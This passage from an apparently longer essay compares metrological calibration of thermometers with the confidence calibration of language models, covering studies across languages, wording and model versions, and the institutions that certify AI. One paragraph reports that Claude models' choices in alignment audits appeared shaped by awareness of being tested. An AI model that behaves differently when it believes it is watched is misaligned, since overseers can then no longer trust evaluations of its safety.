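NIST therefore recommends no fixed date for recalibration. The user plots the triple-point resistance on a chart and returns the thermometer when the change exceeds a chosen limit, which is 0.001 °C in NIST's example. A handbook for accredited laboratories, NIST (2004), sets this limit between 0.002 °C and 0.1 °C, depending on the accuracy the laboratory claims. According to Minor and Strouse, in *Stabilization of SPRTs for ITS-90 Calibrations*, NIST accepts a thermometer for calibration only if its triple-point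 reading settles to within 0.0002 °C in five attempts.

A recalibration date is more useful when the user cannot check drift so easily. ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007) describes a "staircase" method, in which the laboratory lengthens the next interval if the instrument's error at recalibration is below, say, 80% of the permitted maximum, and shortens it if the error is above the maximum. The guidelines advise against keeping any interval fixed without review.

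A thermocouple's calibration is harder to extend to new conditions because the physical model is weaker. Use contaminates or bends the wires, and the voltage then depends on how the temperature varies along their whole length. The 2004 handbook warns that recalibrating a used thermocouple in surroundings unlike its working environment can give highly misleading results, and that checks near room temperature reveal little about drift at much higher temperatures. A language model is more like a worn thermocouple than a platinum coil, because nobody has a theory that predicts its calibration on law questions from its calibration on history questions.

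### Calibrated on average

Confidence calibration guarantees that stated confidence matches accuracy only on average over the questions sampled. For example, a model might answer 100 history questions and 100 law questions, stating 80% confidence each time. If it gets 90 history questions and 70 law questions right, its accuracy is 160 out of 200, or 80%, so the reliability diagram has a single point on the diagonal and the calibration error is zero. But the model is underconfident by 10 percentage points on history and overconfident by 10 on law.

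If h is the proportion of history questions, the share of right answers is 0.70 + 0.20h, which equals 0.80 only when h is one half. A user who asks one history question for every four about law will find 74% of the answers right, and a law firm that asks only about law will find 70% right. With the support engineer's stakes, an answer is worth acting on only when its chance of being right is above 75%. A user with those stakes who trusts the stated 80% will act on every answer and lose an average of 0.2 hours on each legal one.

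Temperature scaling cannot help here, because it moves all the 80% answers together. Correcting the two subjects differently requires sorting the questions by subject and grading enough of each. The same problem can recur within law, if the 70% is an average of 90% on contracts and 50% on tax.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a case of this kind. The model was slightly underconfident overall, and in most conditions it answered every question correctly with an average confidence of 75% to 85%. The exception was moderate Alzheimer-type disease with conflicting information, where features of depression pointed to a different diagnosis. There its average confidence was 72.8%, but it got only 4 of 9 answers right. A model that was right 73% of the time would do this badly on about one in fifteen sets of nine questions, and researchers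 who test many conditions will find some bad results by chance. The condition is worth testing again, but nine answers are too few to establish the size of the gap.

### Multicalibration and its cost

Computer scientists have a stricter requirement, multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. A model is multicalibrated for a list of groups if its confidence matches its accuracy within every group at once. The groups may overlap, such as law questions, questions in Tamil and questions from children. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the error as the largest value, over all groups g, of

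Σ P(g, v) × |v − share right in g at confidence v|,

where the sum runs over the stated confidences v, and P(g, v) is the proportion of all questions that belong to the group and receive that confidence. For the history and law example, each subject gives 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, so the multicalibration error is 0.05 although the ordinary calibration error is zero.

Small groups have little weight because of the factor P(g, v). If 1% of questions come from a group where the model is overconfident by 30 points, that group contributes only 0.003. An evaluator who cares about a small group should also report its error separately.

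Multicalibration mainly requires more graded answers. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, building a predictor with an ordinary calibration error of at most ε takes about 1/ε² examples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ in the worst case when the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. For an error of 0.05, this is roughly 8,000 examples instead of 400, and for 0.01, a million instead of 10,000. Ordinary calibration takes fewer examples because a predictor can achieve it by always stating the overall share of correct answers.

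If the list of groups is fixed, the number of samples needed returns to about 1/ε², since one can sort the questions into cells by which groups they belong to and average within each cell. But ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 cells, so the constant factor may be huge.

Checking an existing model also takes many answers. To estimate what share of its answers at 80% confidence are right, to within 5 percentage points, an evaluator needs about 250 graded answers at that confidence level. Covering that one level takes 12,500 answers for 50 subjects, and 175,000 for 50 subjects in 14 languages. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), measuring how far an existing model falls short can take more computation than training a new one that meets the requirement. The guarantee covers only the groups someone has listed, however many answers the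 evaluator grades.

### Changes of language and subject

In the largest of the recent tests, *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 languages with English. They tested 25 "decision models", which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each of several options. Software typically accepts the top option if its probability is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case on. They used matched versions of the same questions in every language, so differences in difficulty between question sets could not explain the results.

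In English, average confidence was 0.4 points above accuracy. In the other languages, confidence fell about half as much as accuracy, and overconfidence grew in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language. The researchers also set a threshold for each model at which 95% of accepted English answers were right, then applied it unchanged to the other languages.

| Language | Increase in overconfidence (points) | Accepted answers that were right |
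|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 2.7 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | 3.5 | 90.6% |
| Hindi | 2.0 | 91.3% |
| Arabic | 2.3 | 92.4% |
| Chinese | 1.2 | 93.1% |
| Malay | 0.3 | 93.8% |

These increases are averages over many kinds of task, and some tasks had larger ones. Overconfidence in Swahili grew by 11.6 points on questions about whether content was safe, and overconfidence in Tamil grew by 8.4 points on knowledge questions.

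New thresholds, set with 500 graded items per language, brought the share of correct answers among accepted answers back to 94.9% on other items. But the software then accepted only 60% of Tamil answers, against 85% in English, because the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well in Tamil. Temperature scaling on the same items reduced the calibration error from 4.1% to 2.9%. The temperature fitted to English overcorrected in other languages, leaving the models 2.1 points underconfident.

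Machine-translated test questions can understate a model's overconfidence. Overconfidence grew by 1.9 points on items that people had translated, but did not grow on items that a language model had translated for the study. Because the two sets also differed in task and language, the researchers compared human and machine translations of the same items, and overconfidence was again lower on the machine translations. In metrological terms, the machine-translated questions may not be commutable with those that speakers of the language would write.

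Chatbots that express confidence in words have a similar problem. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Mandarin.

When new questions differ in subject or difficulty, how well a calibration holds depends on how different they are. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trained models on one set of factual questions and tested them on another. Its method had a calibration error of 0.067, against 0.085 for standard preference training. Label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less than certain of the right answer, had errors of up to 1.0, the worst possible. *CALIBER* (2026) improved calibration on two unfamiliar question sets after training on mathematics, although confidence still clearly differed from accuracy.

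Transfer between less similar questions often fails. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's internal confidence signals carried over between datasets that needed similar reasoning, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds on one collection of open-domain questions, and the system then accepted no answers from another, which is safe but gives the user no answers. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports a worse failure on very hard biomedical questions, where confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about half the time. This is no better than chance, and rescaling cannot fix it.

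Many open-ended questions have several right answers, which creates a further problem for calibration. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested 15 ways of estimating confidence on models from four families. As the number of valid answers grew, accuracy rose but estimated confidence fell. The effect was stronger in larger models, which have learned more of the valid answers. For example, if a model is asked three times for a French river and replies "Loire", "Seine" and "Rhône", a method based on agreement between answers gives low confidence even though all three are correct. A correction fitted to questions with one right answer would therefore be wrong for questions with several.

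### Changes of wording

Whether wording matters depends on how the evaluator obtains the confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text that came before it. They tested five open models on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. The probability of the answer's tokens averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt.

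The ranking of the answers also changed, with the average AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. A temperature fitted under one prompt therefore can't simply be adjusted for another. The instruction caused most of the change in how token probabilities compared with stated confidence, so a calibration based on token probabilities should include the exact prompt in its conditions of use.

Confidence that a model states as a number seems steadier. *I-CALM* (2026) gave GPT-4o mini four paraphrases of a prompt, and its calibration error varied only slightly. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence in two ways on 100 questions, and the two sets of numbers correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. A high correlation does not show that calibration held, because it would be the same if the second wording raised every confidence by 10 points. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that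 stated confidence was more stable when researchers reworded the request for an answer (0.986 on its robustness score) than when they reworded the request for confidence (0.913).

### Post-training and new versions

The further training that turns a base model into a chatbot changes its calibration more than anything else in these studies. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on a difficult multiple-choice test. The base models had calibration errors between 0.02 and 0.07, and the tuned versions between 0.33 and 0.66. The tuned Gemma-3-27B answered 47.8% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.48. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence must have been about 96%.

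*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found a smaller average rise of 15.8% in six other pairs. Most of the rise came from instruction tuning, and the rest from the chat template, the standard text that marks who is speaking. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the conversational format, since tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

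Further training can repair the damage. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on examples of correct answers restored calibration in a small Qwen model whose last training stage had been reinforcement learning. A metrologist would treat each of these training stages as an adjustment and calibrate the model again afterward.

Fewer studies follow calibration from one released version to the next. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trained a separate program to estimate a model's confidence and reused it at later stages of the model's training. The program remained useful, but less so where the model's internal workings had changed more. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals that could identify which answers an update had made worse. None of them, including the new model's own confidence, was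 reliable across tasks.

The best-designed study of updates, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), compared how old and new versions of three models scored the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote a different justification for each. If all scores shift together, a correction is enough, but if the order of the proposals changes, someone has to score them again. A grader that gives nearly everything the same score should not be used.

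They propose a check of about 200 calls before anyone relies on a new version. Its weakness is the choice of items. The new Gemma was clearly stricter on the test items, but on a wider set of proposals the difference was small and could have been due to chance. The new Mistral's scores still separated good code reviews from bad ones. The check has to resemble the intended use, as with thermocouples. An update to the grader can also change a model's measured calibration even when the model has not changed.

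Unlike passive instruments, models may also notice that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's alignment audits, 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts showed signs that awareness of being tested had shaped the model's choices, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. It also reports that Anthropic acknowledges this affects its confidence in the model's safety. These audits did not test confidence on factual questions.

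### Checking calibration in real use

A user can get some warning of change by keeping a fixed set of questions with known answers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning such a set whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or settings change, and going back to the old version if reliability drops materially. This resembles the triple-point check but is weaker, because nobody knows how a change on the fixed questions relates to a change on other questions.

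Better evidence would come from calibration curves that a developer publishes before release and an independent evaluator checks afterwards. The developer would give separate curves for each subject and language, and name the model version, prompt, grader and method of obtaining confidence. It would also state in advance how large a gap counts as failure, as thermometer users do with their control charts. After release, the evaluator would grade the model's answers to a random sample of questions from real use. About 400 answers in each group would give a margin of error of 4 points where the model's stated confidence is 80%.

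Separate curves are useful even before the check. If answers given with 80% confidence are correct 90% of the time in history and 70% of the time in law, a firm whose questions are nine-tenths legal and one-tenth historical can work out that 80% confidence corresponds to 72% accuracy for its own mixture.

If the curves stayed within the stated limits over several releases, and in subjects the developer had not tested, users would have good grounds to trust the next set of curves, even without a theory of why they hold. If the curves held only for the groups tested, every new use would need its own calibration. The result would not apply to questions like the accountant's, which have no agreed answer and would have to be left out of the sample.

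Timing may be the hardest part. If the evaluator needs three months to collect and grade the answers, and the developer replaces the model four months after release, users have a checked calibration curve for only one month. The developer could extend that period by keeping the old version available, which would also let users who depend on its calibration decide when to switch.

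## What existing institutions certify about AI systems

Checking a developer's calibration curves would take an independent body whose verdict both the developer and the users accept. Accredited laboratories fill that role for thermometers. Several institutions now do related work on AI, but buyers can easily misread their certificates, which may cover only a company's paperwork, one version of a product or a score on one test.

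| Institution or scheme | What it examines | Against what | What the verdict covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CIPM's task group on AI | Vocabulary, regulation and methods | No reference yet | No verdict; the group writes guidance |
| NPL's Centre for AI Measurement | Methods and tools for testing AI | Still to be developed | No certificate in its contract |
| NIST's face-recognition tests | Algorithms that match faces | Photographs of known people | A test score |
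| LNE's AI certificate | How a company designs, tests and maintains AI | LNE's own requirements | A company's procedures |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | How a company manages AI | A documentary standard | A company's procedures |
| Laboratories accredited under ISO/IEC 17025 | Products within the laboratory's scope | The test method named in the scope | A result for the item tested |
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous abilities and safeguards of advanced models | Tasks with set goals, and expert judgement | Findings about one model version |
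| MLCommons' AILuminate | Whether a chatbot's replies are harmful | Other language models | A grade for a product |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy of high-risk systems | Metrics the provider declares | A product |
| Auditors hired under a White House accord | Companies' internal controls | Minimum standards due in January 2027 | A company's procedures |

### Metrology institutes

The highest authority in metrology is the General Conference on Weights and Measures (CGPM). BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026) lists the resolutions from its October 2026 meeting in Versailles. The title of Resolution 3, "On the further digital transformation of the global metrology system", does not mention AI, but the draft text did. As Rourke quotes it, the draft encouraged the CIPM to facilitate "the advancement of digital metrology for artificial intelligence (AI) and complex systems", including large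 networks of sensors. Its other clauses concerned machine-readable units and common data formats. The AI clause is a request to the CIPM to promote a field of work, and does not provide a reference for AI answers or a service for checking them.

BIPM is also unlikely to offer such a service soon. According to BIPM's minutes, its director told the CIPM in March 2026 that its role in the digital transformation was to coordinate and did not include significant new digital services. The first draft of its budget for 2028 to 2031 totalled about €64 million, and one committee member warned that many national institutes were losing staff and closing activities.

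The CIPM's Forum on Metrology and Digitalization has a task group on AI, chaired by Martin Koval of the Czech Metrology Institute. Its remit, in BIPM's *FORUM-MD Task Group on Building Safe and Trustworthy AI*, includes "the provision of metrological services to support the conformity assessment of AI", which is close to the job of a calibration laboratory. Its listed activities are more modest: writing a vocabulary showing where metrologists and AI researchers use words differently, comparing existing AI tests with metrological methods, and advising the CIPM on traceability, uncertainty and bias.

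Its first substantial document is a survey of AI regulation around the world. According to OIML's *AI Regulation*, the survey covers regulation as of 2024. In March 2026 the forum still had to review the draft before publication, and in April OIML's *Examples of international activities* (2026) described it as due soon. A survey of laws can still be useful after a two-year delay if someone updates it, whereas a set of test questions might have leaked by then.

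Britain has committed more money. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) records a contract with NPL worth £10.5 million before tax, awarded without a competition and running from April 2026 to March 2030. That is about €12 million, nearly a fifth of BIPM's draft four-year budget. The contract covers research on evaluating AI systems, particularly highly capable ones; help for companies developing assurance products; and coordination with others in the field. It does not mention issuing certificates or calibrating anything.

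NPL announced its Centre for AI Measurement in January 2026 and said it aimed to get trustworthy assurance tools to market faster. The programme for the launch, scheduled for 10 November, included talks on moving "from frameworks to protocols" and on AI measurement protocols in use. The first speaker was James Adams, who, according to NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, works on testing police face-recognition systems and reporting how their performance varies between demographic groups. Face recognition is a good place for a metrology institute to start because the tester knows who is in each photograph.

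NIST has tested face-recognition algorithms in the same way for many years. It runs developers' software on large collections of images and publishes how often each algorithm matches two different people or fails to match two pictures of the same person. It does not approve or certify the algorithms.

NIST has also distributed something close to a reference set for classifiers. In the 1990s it issued collections of handwritten digits, each labelled with the digit the writer had been asked to write. One came mainly from Census Bureau employees and another from high-school students. Yann LeCun and colleagues found the employees' digits much cleaner and easier to recognise, so they mixed the two to build the MNIST test set. A classifier's score therefore depended on whose handwriting the tester chose, even though each digit had a definite answer and NIST had supplied the labels.

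NIST's current work on language models deals mainly with methods. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. The second figure has a larger uncertainty because another sample of questions might have been harder. This addresses part of the problem for the law firm with mostly legal questions, but it assumes the answer key is correct.

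LNE is the only national metrology institute in this group that issues a certificate for AI. Since 2021 it has certified the processes by which companies design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI systems, using requirements it drew up with others. Its assessors can ask whether the developer documented its test data and checked performance before release, but the certificate does not give a value and uncertainty for the accuracy of the system's answers.

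### Certificates and test scores

The best-known certificate for AI companies is based on ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. The standard requires a company to set an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, carry out internal audits and correct what goes wrong. The company decides what to measure and how. One developer might have doctors grade its chatbot's replies while another, with different risks, counts user complaints, and auditors could find that both meet the standard.

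In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredits the organizations that audit and certify others. BMTA, the British Measurement and Testing Association, reported in July 2024 that UKAS was developing accreditation for certifiers of AI management systems, and in January 2026 that UKAS had granted BSI, the national standards body, "the world's first accreditation" for the certification of AI. The claim to be first must be narrow, because Anthropic had announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate a year earlier, from a certifier that an American accreditation body had assessed.

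The certification chain for management systems resembles the calibration chain above a thermometer, with an accreditation body at the top, a certifier in the middle and a company at the bottom. However, it passes down only assurance of competence. UKAS checks that BSI can audit a management system, and BSI checks that the company has one, but nobody in the chain holds reference answers for checking an AI system's outputs. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for these certifiers, forbids using a management-system mark on a product or in any way that suggests the product itself conforms.

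Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 comes closer to certifying a system's answers, because it concerns tests. It already covers tests of some AI products. For example, NIST's accreditation programme assesses laboratories that test biometric systems, including by trying to fool the systems with photographs or masks. If a laboratory makes 150 attempts with masks and none succeeds, it can state with 95% confidence that the success rate for masks like these is below about 2%, since a system with a true rate of 2% would block all 150 only about one time in twenty. The result applies only to the version tested and that kind of mask.

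Such a result may not last. Rourke reports that at the forum's March 2026 workshop, Thomas Doms of TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, warned that updates and drift can change an AI system's performance after deployment, and called for monitoring throughout the system's life.

ISO/IEC 17025 would not rule out testing a chatbot's answers. When traceability to the SI is technically impossible, it lets a laboratory use a clearly described method or consensus standard that is accepted as fit for its purpose and supported by suitable comparisons. The triage institute's definition of four levels of urgency, with the doctors' key, could perhaps qualify if doctors, regulators and accreditation bodies accepted it.

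The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models, often before release, for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make weapons. Some tests give results nearly as definite as a Lean proof, because the model either takes control of a simulated network or fails to. Others require expert judgement, for instance on whether a reply about chemistry would help a novice. The institute has stated that its evaluations do not aim to designate any system as safe, so its findings are not certificates. They are also weak evidence of ordinary accuracy, since a model that is excellent at breaking into networks may still often be wrong about tax.

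### Grades for free text

MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for measuring the speed of computer hardware, also grades chatbots' open-ended replies. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, tests a chatbot with thousands of prompts across twelve categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. Specially trained language models identify which replies break the benchmark's written rules.

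The grade depends on how often the chatbot breaks the rules compared with a reference system, which MLCommons derived from the results of small open-weight models. A chatbot with fewer than half as many violations as the reference gets "very good", one with up to 1.5 times as many gets "good", and one with up to three times as many gets "fair". The top grade requires that fewer than 0.1% of replies break the rules.

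If the reference breaks the rules in 4% of replies, a chatbot that breaks them in 3% is graded "good". If MLCommons then replaced the reference with a safer one that broke the rules in 1.5% of replies, the same chatbot would have twice the reference's rate and be graded "fair", although its replies had not changed. By contrast, WHO tries to keep the International Unit the same size when it replaces an ampoule. A moving scale may be reasonable for a safety benchmark, because expectations rise, but users then need to know both references to compare grades from different versions.

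One of the hazards is specialised advice, including medical and legal advice. A chatbot that refused every such question would avoid all violations in that category without answering any question correctly. The benchmark measures whether replies are harmful by its rules, so a chatbot with a perfect grade could still make many mistakes about dosages or deadlines elsewhere.

### What the law asks for

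The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring measurement. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy level and its metric in the instructions for use. The European Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with organisations "such as metrology and benchmarking authorities".

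The triage chatbot would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes systems for triaging emergency patients. Its provider would have to declare an accuracy, but Article 15 does not specify the answer key for measuring it. The evaluator who counted only sampling error found 78% ± 3%, and the full chain gave 80% ± 10%. A provider could truthfully declare 78% ± 3% if it defined the metric as "share of replies that our grader passed". A hospital comparing that figure with a competitor's 83% could not tell whether the difference came from the chatbots or the graders.

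General advice to the accountant about becoming a nurse would probably fall outside the list, which covers systems that employers use to select candidates.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties in most listed uses. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2027 instead, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. For most listed uses, including recruitment, the provider assesses its own system. Medical devices that already need an outside body's review will still need it. The delay leaves time to develop the measurement methods that Article 15 mentions, if someone funds the work.

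The nearest equivalent in the United States is voluntary. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies will therefore hire auditors before anyone has published the standards, though the auditors can begin by finding out what controls exist. Financial auditors also work for the companies they audit, but they compare the accounts with published accounting rules and with records such as bank statements. Auditors of AI controls will have published standards in January at the earliest. To check whether a model's answers were right, they would also need records to compare the answers with.

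### The nearest cases in medicine and law

None of these institutions certifies that an individual open-ended answer is correct, or that a language model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Exceptions are most likely in medicine and law, because regulators there already decide who and what may give advice.

Medical regulators authorise AI products on the basis of tests against a reference when the output is narrow. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and reports whether a diabetic patient has more than mild eye disease, without needing a doctor to interpret the result. In the trial behind the decision, published that year by Michael Abràmoff and colleagues, specialists at an independent reading centre provided the reference, using more detailed images than the software had. The software detected 87.2% of cases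 and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without the disease.

Even these figures do not give the chance that a particular result is right, because that also depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have the disease, the software would correctly flag about 87 and wrongly flag about 84 of the other 900, so only about half of its positive results would be correct. At a clinic where a quarter of patients have the disease, about three quarters of positive results would be correct. The FDA authorised the software for a stated use, but doctors still have to work out what a result means for their own patients.

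In 2025 the German company Validated Medical Information obtained European certification for Prof. Valmed, a language model product that answers doctors' questions in free text from a curated collection of medical documents. Because it is a class IIb medical device, an independent certification body had to review the manufacturer's quality system and technical evidence before the product could be sold for this use. The certificate covers the product as a whole, and doctors are expected to judge each answer.

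Utah went further in letting software act alone. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic can renew certain prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Even if all 250 were right, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2%, by the same reasoning as with the masks. The reference is the doctors' judgement, as it would be for the triage panel, and the system makes a decision with few possible outcomes.

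In law, the clearest case is Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised the firm in May 2025, much as it would any other. The regulator noted that the system would not propose relevant case law, where language models have a high risk of error, and that it would need the client's approval before taking a step. Named solicitors remain accountable for the system's work.

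Forensic science comes closest to certifying a system's confidence. Software that compares two voice recordings can report a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observed similarity is if the same person spoke in both than if two different people did. A system that too often produces high ratios, such as 1,000, for different speakers will mislead a court. In a 2021 consensus on validating these systems, Geoffrey Morrison and colleagues called for the ratios to be well calibrated, and for laboratories to test the systems on recordings from known speakers under conditions like those of the case.

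Accreditation bodies assess forensic laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025, so an institution can review evidence that stated confidence is trustworthy. In forensic voice comparison, this is possible because there is a collection of recordings whose speakers are known. The output is also a number that answers one well-defined question, whereas a chatbot may be asked about anything.

### Starting with the institution

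Supporters of a role for metrology in AI can accept all this and still argue that institutions should start before the references exist. Duncan, of NPL, makes this case in *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI*. He argues that national institutes are independent of the companies whose products they would test, have long experience of evaluating uncertainty, and could use their international network to help keep methods consistent across borders. He suggests that they supply benchmark datasets built from calibrated measurements, and expects the most demand in regulated fields such as healthcare, finance and aerospace.

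Duncan's proposal is strongest for AI that interprets measurements. An institute could photograph a thousand instrument displays whose readings it knew and use them to test the software that Fluke is developing. But he also argues that, because the institutes specialise in tracing measurements from a primary standard to the point of use, they can do the same for AI systems. This assumes that a primary standard exists. Calibrated instruments can make the blood-pressure figure in a medical question traceable, but they can't establish the right advice for the patient.

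Laboratory medicine offers a better precedent for building the institution early. In 1998 a European directive required makers of diagnostic tests to trace the values of their calibrators to higher-order references where these were available, but it did not list them. In 2002 the CIPM and two other international organisations set up the Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine. The committee reviews reference materials, methods and laboratories that others nominate, and lists those that meet its criteria in a public database. The database has about 1,000 entries and receives around 100 new submissions a year, according to BIPM's March 2026 minutes.

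A similar committee for AI could respond to Article 15. It could review test sets built by universities or medical colleges, publish each set's stated uncertainty, and record how its maintainers keep it from leaking. It would not need to write any test questions itself. The existing committee is cheap to run. According to the minutes, its annual operating costs are about €120,000 for staff at BIPM and €10,000 for maintaining the database, though experts elsewhere do much of the reviewing.

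The committee arranged for ChatGPT to search its database. In tests during development, the results were accurate but not always reproducible. When a CIPM member worried that wrong answers from ChatGPT could damage the database's reputation, the committee's executive secretary, Robert Wielgosz, suggested checking them against the database's own search engine. Because the committee maintains the database, it can serve as a reference for checking answers to questions such as which reference methods exist for measuring a particular hormone.

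The precedent is limited because chemists had developed many reference methods before the committee began to list them. BIPM also had earlier standards to work from. The Metre Convention created it in 1875, and the makers of the international prototypes of the metre and kilogram, approved in 1889, copied the old French metre and kilogram. A committee for AI answers could immediately list proof checkers and some well-documented answer keys, but it would have little to list for advice on symptoms and probably nothing for career advice.

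Even without a reference, an institution could usefully compare evaluators with one another. Suppose NPL's centre sent the same 500 chatbot replies to six laboratories for grading, and they marked 71%, 74%, 77%, 78%, 81% and 87% of the replies right. The average is 78% and the standard deviation is about 5.6 points. Because all six graded the same replies, sampling can't explain the spread. A customer who paid one laboratory for a score could typically expect a second laboratory's score to differ by several points. The centre could then find out which instructions the laboratories had read differently, reword them and repeat the exercise.

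If the next round gave results between 76% and 80%, the laboratories could offer a grading procedure that gives similar results wherever a customer has it done. No such procedure exists today. Regnault achieved roughly this with air thermometers. A developer could no longer shop around for a lenient grader, and a regulator could compare the figures that two providers declared under Article 15.

Critics would reply that a certificate based on this exercise still covers only the procedure. All six laboratories might use the same answer key, in which the correct advice for a symptom that needs attention today is to wait a week. Their close agreement might then do harm if a hospital mistook the ±2 points of uncertainty in the grading for the uncertainty in the chatbot's accuracy.

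The reply is correct, but it mainly concerns what the certificate may claim. A laboratory could truthfully certify that on a given date it asked a named version of the chatbot 1,000 questions from a named set, that its grader passed 78% of the replies, and that other laboratories using the same key would probably find between 74% and 82%. It could add that the key records the judgement of nine doctors and that nobody has checked it against patient outcomes. A hospital could use this to choose between two chatbots, and would know that it still had to examine the key. If the laboratory also collected the model's stated confidence, it could certify how closely that confidence matched the key's verdicts, with the same warning.

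Problems would arise if the developer shortened the certificate's findings to "certified 78% accurate" or to a badge. NIST already has to tell customers not to present its calibration reports as endorsements, even though the references for the instruments it calibrates are among the best in science. A body that certified chatbots would need a similar rule, and someone to enforce it, before it issued its first certificate.
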